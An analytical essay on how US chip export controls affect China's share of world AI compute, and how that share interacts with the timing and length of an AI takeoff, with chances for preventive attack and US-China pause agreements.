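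*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what they gain through American models and smuggled chips. The distinction matters for how the lag would change if American progress slowed, because a developer that depends heavily on distillation may stay a few months behind for years without being able to overtake the model it learns from.

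Published research has a similar effect. When an American or Chinese laboratory describes a better training method, others can use it without repeating the failed experiments that led to it. DeepSeek's papers help both its Chinese competitors and American companies that have far more chips.

A country can also protect its best models from a chip shortage by concentrating its chips. If the 100,000 chips in Heim and Huang's example were H100s, they would equal less than 6 per cent of the compute in China in spring 2026. The government or a few large companies could assemble that many for one project while universities and smaller firms went without. The leading model might then show no sign of the shortage, even if it was holding back most of the country's AI research.

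A chip shortage should reduce the number of experiments a developer runs before it weakens the developer's flagship model. The developer can postpone risky ideas and concentrate its chips on one training run, though this would make later models somewhat worse. Moonshot expects longer intervals between releases, which would fit this pattern.

Limits on serving users might appear even sooner, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Kumar and Sahu argue that China can't yet make enough chips to use models like V4 throughout its economy, and that slow links between chips waste much of the capacity it has. When Nvidia stopped shipping H200s, a Chinese analyst told Tao that companies planning to run models on them would have to revise those plans.

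On the other hand, more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June, according to an official estimate that Tao cites. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. A severe shortage should have pushed V4 Pro's price up, unless DeepSeek was selling at a loss or restricting how much customers could use. Figures on response times, usage limits and rejected requests would help settle this, but Chinese companies rarely publish them.

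## What the delay implies for the timing of an AI takeoff

In ordinary times, halving a country's relative compute may set its best models back by only about three months. The loss could be greater in a takeoff, when AI systems do most of the AI research and a country can run only as many of them as its chips allow. The case for caring about the date of a takeoff has two premises and a conclusion:

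1. How far a country gets in a takeoff depends on how much compute it has, compared with its rivals, when the takeoff happens.
2. A controlled country's share of world compute is lowest during a limited period some years after the control.
3. A takeoff during that period therefore opens the largest gap between the controlled country and its rivals, while a takeoff before it or long after it opens a smaller one.

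The conclusion also needs the takeoff to be short enough for the starting share to count.

### How much compute matters in a takeoff

In 2025 the AI Futures Project modelled a takeoff in which AI systems, each as good as the best human researchers, multiplied the research workforce a thousandfold. In the model, research sped up only 25-fold, because researchers, human or AI, need chips to test their ideas. Nobody can check this result yet, but the group also points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour.

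Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a takeoff and assumes that compute has diminishing returns, so that a country must quadruple its research compute to double its pace. The table applies this rule to the case in which China's own factories supply all its new chips from the start of 2026.

| Takeoff begins | China's share of world compute | Rest of the world's compute per unit of China's | Rest of the world's research pace compared with China's |
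|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 9.0% | 10 | 3.2 times |
| End of 2026 | 5.8% | 16 | 4.0 times |
| End of 2027 | 3.2% | 30 | 5.5 times |
| End of 2028 | 2.1% | 47 | 6.8 times |
| End of 2029 | 2.9% | 33 | 5.8 times |
| End of 2030 | 6.5% | 14 | 3.8 times |

China's compute disadvantage is almost five times as large at the end of 2028 as at the start of 2026, but its disadvantage in research pace only doubles. The gap would be much the same if takeoff came a year before or after China's low point. These figures treat the rest of the world as a single project, which exaggerates the gap, and the recovery in 2030 depends on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory.

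A country that is behind can also copy the leader. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, so its own chips matter less while it has something to copy. They matter more if the leader stops, because the follower then needs 12 months to catch up, or 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. The 81 per cent is an estimate that Gan derived from the AI Futures Project's guesses about the American lead.

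Owners can also redirect their chips in a takeoff. Gan assumes a leading AI company normally uses about 45 per cent of its compute to serve customers, and it could run AI researchers on some of those chips instead. If Chinese companies put 80 per cent of their compute into research while American companies put in 40 per cent, China's disadvantage in research compute would halve. Redirection also shortens part of the usual one-to-two-year delay between chips and models, because an AI researcher can run on any suitable chip that works today, though the researcher's quality still depends on the chips its developer had earlier.

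### Does the gap close in the 2030s?

The argument that the US advantage is temporary holds only if China's share of AI computing power recovers. That will not happen this decade if China gets chips only from its own factories and their output stays near 1 per cent of Nvidia's. In that case, a later takeoff would favour the United States even more.

In its 2025 essay, the AI Futures Project put the American share of advanced chips at 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. It expected both to stay about the same through 2027, so it did not rely on a dip in China's share. It placed the crucial period of the takeoff in 2027 and 2028, when Chinese chipmakers would still be catching up. It agreed that China would be "in a strong position" if the takeoff came in the 2030s instead, partly because China has more energy.

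Enforcement of the controls could move that date. The AI Futures Project thought that China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stayed mediocre, but that strict controls on equipment and components could delay Chinese independence until the late 2030s. It described the choice as between a slight American lead that almost disappears by 2030 and a strong lead that lasts until 2035 or beyond.

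The group argues for the near-term part of its claim in some detail, using evidence on spending, chip prices and Chinese manufacturing. The part about the 2030s relies more on judgement. The prediction that America's lead will almost disappear by 2030 also looks too pessimistic, since the group later forecast that China would have only about 16 per cent of world compute by then.

In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas takes the opposite view of the timing. He thinks China can match the largest American clusters in the near term by pooling modified Nvidia chips, smuggled chips and domestic chips. But he expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, and thinks this approach will then fail.

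Harithas compares China's supply with the size of one training run, while the AI Futures Project looks at the growth of Chinese chipmaking. In the table's scenario, China has about 5 million H100e at the end of 2028 and 33 million at the end of 2030, so a training run that needed a few million chips would not exclude China. Harithas would be right if Chinese memory production fell short of expectations, or if training runs kept growing about fivefold a year into the 2030s, though that growth would require enormous spending.

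### Short and long takeoffs

The turnover time of the world's AI chip stock, the inverse of its turnover rate, is about a year at current growth. A takeoff much shorter than a year depends mainly on the stock of chips at the start, while a much longer one depends on who makes the new chips.

Suppose a controlled country has 5 per cent of the world's compute when a takeoff begins, and then receives either 1 or 17 per cent of new compute. The lower figure is close to what China might supply for itself in 2028, and the higher is the share implied by the AI Futures Project's later forecast.

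| Length of takeoff | Yearly growth in world additions | World stock at the end that was there at the start | Final share with 1% of new compute | Final share with 17% of new compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5-fold | 77% | 4.1% | 7.7% |
| 18 months | 2.5-fold | 22% | 1.9% | 14.4% |
| 8 years | 1.3-fold | 6% | 1.2% | 16.3% |

Suppose the country starts with 15 per cent of the world's compute instead of 5, perhaps because the control is recent, and still gets only 1 per cent of new compute. It ends the three-month takeoff with almost 12 per cent instead of 4. After eight years it has 1.8 per cent instead of 1.2, so by then its larger stockpile makes almost no difference.

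Even the three-month row probably overstates the effect of new chips. Chips often take a few months to go from sale to use, so most of those that come into use during a three-month takeoff would already have been on their way to a data centre when it began.

The 18-month case may be the most relevant because, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that a full-speed takeoff takes that long to go from an AI that automates coding to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. More than three quarters of the compute available at the end of the takeoff would have arrived during it. In Gan's version, the second half of the capability gain comes in the last three months, after most of these chips have arrived.

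A new chip factory takes two to five years to build, so existing factories would have to make nearly all the chips for an 18-month takeoff. The country that controls those factories has the advantage, even if its rival has a large stockpile. A country under export controls could build enough new factories to change the result only if the takeoff lasted many years.

### Can chip policy act in time?

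In 2025, David Manheim doubted that policies on chip production would matter much. He thought they would come too late to affect a fast takeoff, because new factories and power plants would make no difference before 2028. If AI developed gradually, he expected chips to go to whoever could earn the most from them.

One reader replied that Manheim had left out the years from 2025 to 2035, when controls could matter most. Even if Chinese and American models were equally good, a tenfold compute advantage would let America run ten times as many AI agents. Erich Grunewald added that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could both affect models by about 2030, soon enough to matter even if the takeoff came fairly early. He expected China to lack the most advanced lithography machines for at least five more years, and thought controls could still affect its access to compute in the 2030s or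 even the 2040s.

Manheim accepted Grunewald's dates and agreed that he had oversimplified by contrasting short timelines with long ones. He also accepted that rented chips are a worse substitute for owned ones than he had assumed, and that the controls keep Chinese companies from getting large amounts of compute. His revised view was that export controls probably matter.

Manheim did not concede that production policy matters. He pointed out that extra chips that start to arrive in 2030 don't help if the takeoff is already under way by then. He expected Chinese investment to overwhelm Western production if the takeoff comes after 2035. Grunewald doubted this, citing a forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together. Manheim also thought that if timelines are very short,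 fights over hardware might damage the cooperation needed to keep AI under control.

Grunewald's case is strong if takeoff comes two to ten years after a control. It is weaker if takeoff comes within a year, unless the control cuts off compute already in use, as a ban on rentals does.

In *2028* (May 2026), the AI company Anthropic argues for acting at once. It expects transformative AI by 2028, and thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by then if it closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops Chinese developers from distilling American models. Anthropic warns that this opportunity may not last long.

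Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It competes with Chinese developers, and it wants the government to restrict those developers' access to chips, protect American models from distillation and promote American AI abroad, all of which would help its business. That does not make the argument wrong, but the size and date of the lead need independent support.

The rough formula for the lag between Chinese and American models supports only the lower end of Anthropic's range. The average lag since 2023 has been seven months. China's compute would have to fall threefold relative to its rivals' to raise the lag to 12 months, and about 40-fold to raise it to 24 months. Even if China had relied entirely on its own factories from the start of 2026, the fall would be threefold by the end of 2027 and less than fivefold a year later. Ending distillation could lengthen the lag further,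 but nobody knows by how much.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding objected in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that Anthropic assumes its two-year window. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive expected such AI in 2026 or 2027. Ding's research found that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies. If AI also takes ten years or more, the drawbacks of the controls matter more. The controls encourage China to develop its own chips and encourage suppliers in other countries to avoid American technology.

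Ding's history is good evidence about how slowly whole economies adopt a technology, but weaker evidence about a takeoff, which could happen inside a few AI companies before most other firms had reorganised. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives reasons to expect a near date beyond Anthropic's own expectation. In July 2026 he put his median for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028, citing growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete and in AI companies' revenue (Rodriguez and Cox, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 2026). That date happens to coincide with China's low point in the first table, but the table assumes much stricter controls than the real ones.

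### Fixed thresholds, pooled chips and faster factories

A country with a small share of world compute may still be able to do great harm, such as disabling power grids, because that ability depends on its absolute amount of compute. In the first table's scenario, China's compute almost triples between the start of 2026 and the end of 2028 while its share falls by three quarters. At the rate of progress RAND cited, better algorithms would also make up for a 47-fold shortage of compute in less than four years, though the leader would have advanced further by then.

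Delaying a dangerous capability still has some value if the leader uses the time to prepare. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers used its Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. A delay of a few months would be worth much less against a threat that cannot be fixed quickly.

China could also offset a low national share of compute by giving most of its chips to one project. The AI Futures Project assumed that a single Chinese project would have 10% of the world's compute, out of China's 15%, while the leading American company would have 15% to 20%, out of America's 75%. America would then have five times as much compute as China, but its leading company would have at most twice as much as the Chinese project.

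Pooling can bring China close to parity if the higher estimates of its current share of world compute are right, but not when its share is at its low point. If China held 2.1 per cent of world compute and pooled the same two thirds of it, its project would have 1.4 per cent, and the leading American company would have 11 to 14 times as much. The American government could also merge its companies' efforts if it felt threatened.

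A takeoff might speed up chip production. AI systems could design better chips, raise factory yields or run robots that build new plants, and a faster supply of new chips would make the stock of chips each side starts with less important. It is unclear whether this would help China or its rivals more. If China's rivals lead in AI, they would have the better systems first, and they already have access to the best factories, but China has more manufacturing of other kinds to build on.

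In a short takeoff, China would have little time to benefit. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia. The objection is more serious if the takeoff lasts several years, but it is mostly an assertion, since nobody knows yet how much AI can speed up building a chip factory.

### Who gains by hurrying

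Whether a temporary gap gives the leader a reason to hurry depends on whether the low point has passed. In the first table, the American-led advantage keeps growing until the end of 2028, so a leader that trusted its controls would gain compute relative to China by waiting until then. It would have reason to hurry after that, or earlier if it expected the controls to leak.

Another argument for hurrying would apply even if both countries had the same number of chips. In Perry World House's collection of papers *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the long, ambiguous period before human-level AI is itself dangerous, because governments may miscalculate, and that moving faster could improve stability. The title of another paper in the collection warns that unbridled competition "invites disaster".

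The controlled country, by contrast, may want to act while its share is falling, before its position gets worse, by stealing models, sabotaging its rival or even attacking. In a passage from *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* quoted in Import AI, Burdette and Demelash write that the danger of preventive attack is greatest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. A short takeoff near the low point in the controlled country's share would closely fit that description.

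The length of the takeoff affects whether China could respond. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the arguments by the think tank IAPS, concludes that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and react, unless a breakthrough caused a sudden jump. It also concludes that even a very capable AI probably could not easily overcome nuclear deterrence, which would make falling behind less frightening.

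*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that a policy of striking early has no obvious threshold for attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. In a one-round game in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, cooperation gives the United States and China the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other.

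China's current behaviour looks more like waiting. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Chinese national programmes aim to use AI in manufacturing, health care, research and government services. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy in which China accepts a lag of one or two years, applies AI quickly and spends about ten years catching up in chips. That plan is sensible if the takeoff is slow or comes late, but if it is fast and comes in 2028, China will have waited through its weakest years.

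Negotiation is the remaining option, and a country with few chips may still have leverage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and China threatens war if American development continues. The two countries agree to monitor mainly the American side, since China has too little compute to need much monitoring. In return, China might receive older models or a share of the economic gains. The scenario illustrates how such a bargain could work but is not evidence that either government would accept it.

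### Slower takeoffs and agreements

A compute lead can give the leader time to be careful. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold compute lead amounts to one to two years, while the safety rules under discussion in late 2025 would add only 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training. The lag formula gives about ten months for a tenfold lead, which is still far longer than the delay such rules would cause.

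Chips keep accumulating during a long pause, so a follower that cheats later catches up faster. In Gan's model, a follower that secretly breaks a mutual pause on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it cheats after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. Each side therefore has to detect cheating sooner as the pause goes on. In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive to sustain the agreement after about 19 months, or 32 months if monitoring costs half as much.

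Gan assumes that both countries' compute grows at the same rate. The follower's catch-up time should shrink more slowly than in these figures if its share of compute is still falling, and more quickly if its share is recovering. An agreement that begins when the follower's share is near its low point would start with the most time to respond to cheating, but would need stricter monitoring every year afterwards.

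At the low point, the controlled country has the most to gain from a pause and the leader has the most to lose, because the controlled country's share would recover in the meantime. Anthropic expects a large American lead to make safety talks with China more productive, while Ding expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation. Both claims are assertions, though these incentives give some support to each.

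AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends an agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Over ten years, today's stockpiles would hardly matter and China would have time to build many more factories. Letting other countries catch up is part of the plan. This would be a large concession for an American government that values its lead, although the plan's supporters think racing is much more dangerous.

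If such an agreement collapsed, Kokotajlo thinks both countries could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they stopped. At the current rate of growth, a tenfold increase would take about two and a half years and a hundredfold increase about five. His group therefore proposes that the countries build new data centres in places where the rival could destroy them without starting a war. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's designers see a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, so this precaution is central to the plan.

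Old chips would still need monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes methods for finding existing chips, which controls on new exports do not affect. A hidden stock of a million H100e would be 2 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2026 but only about 0.2 per cent at the end of 2030 in the first table's scenario, so it would become steadily less useful for winning a race. But if algorithms kept improving during the pause, the same chips could train a more capable model every year.
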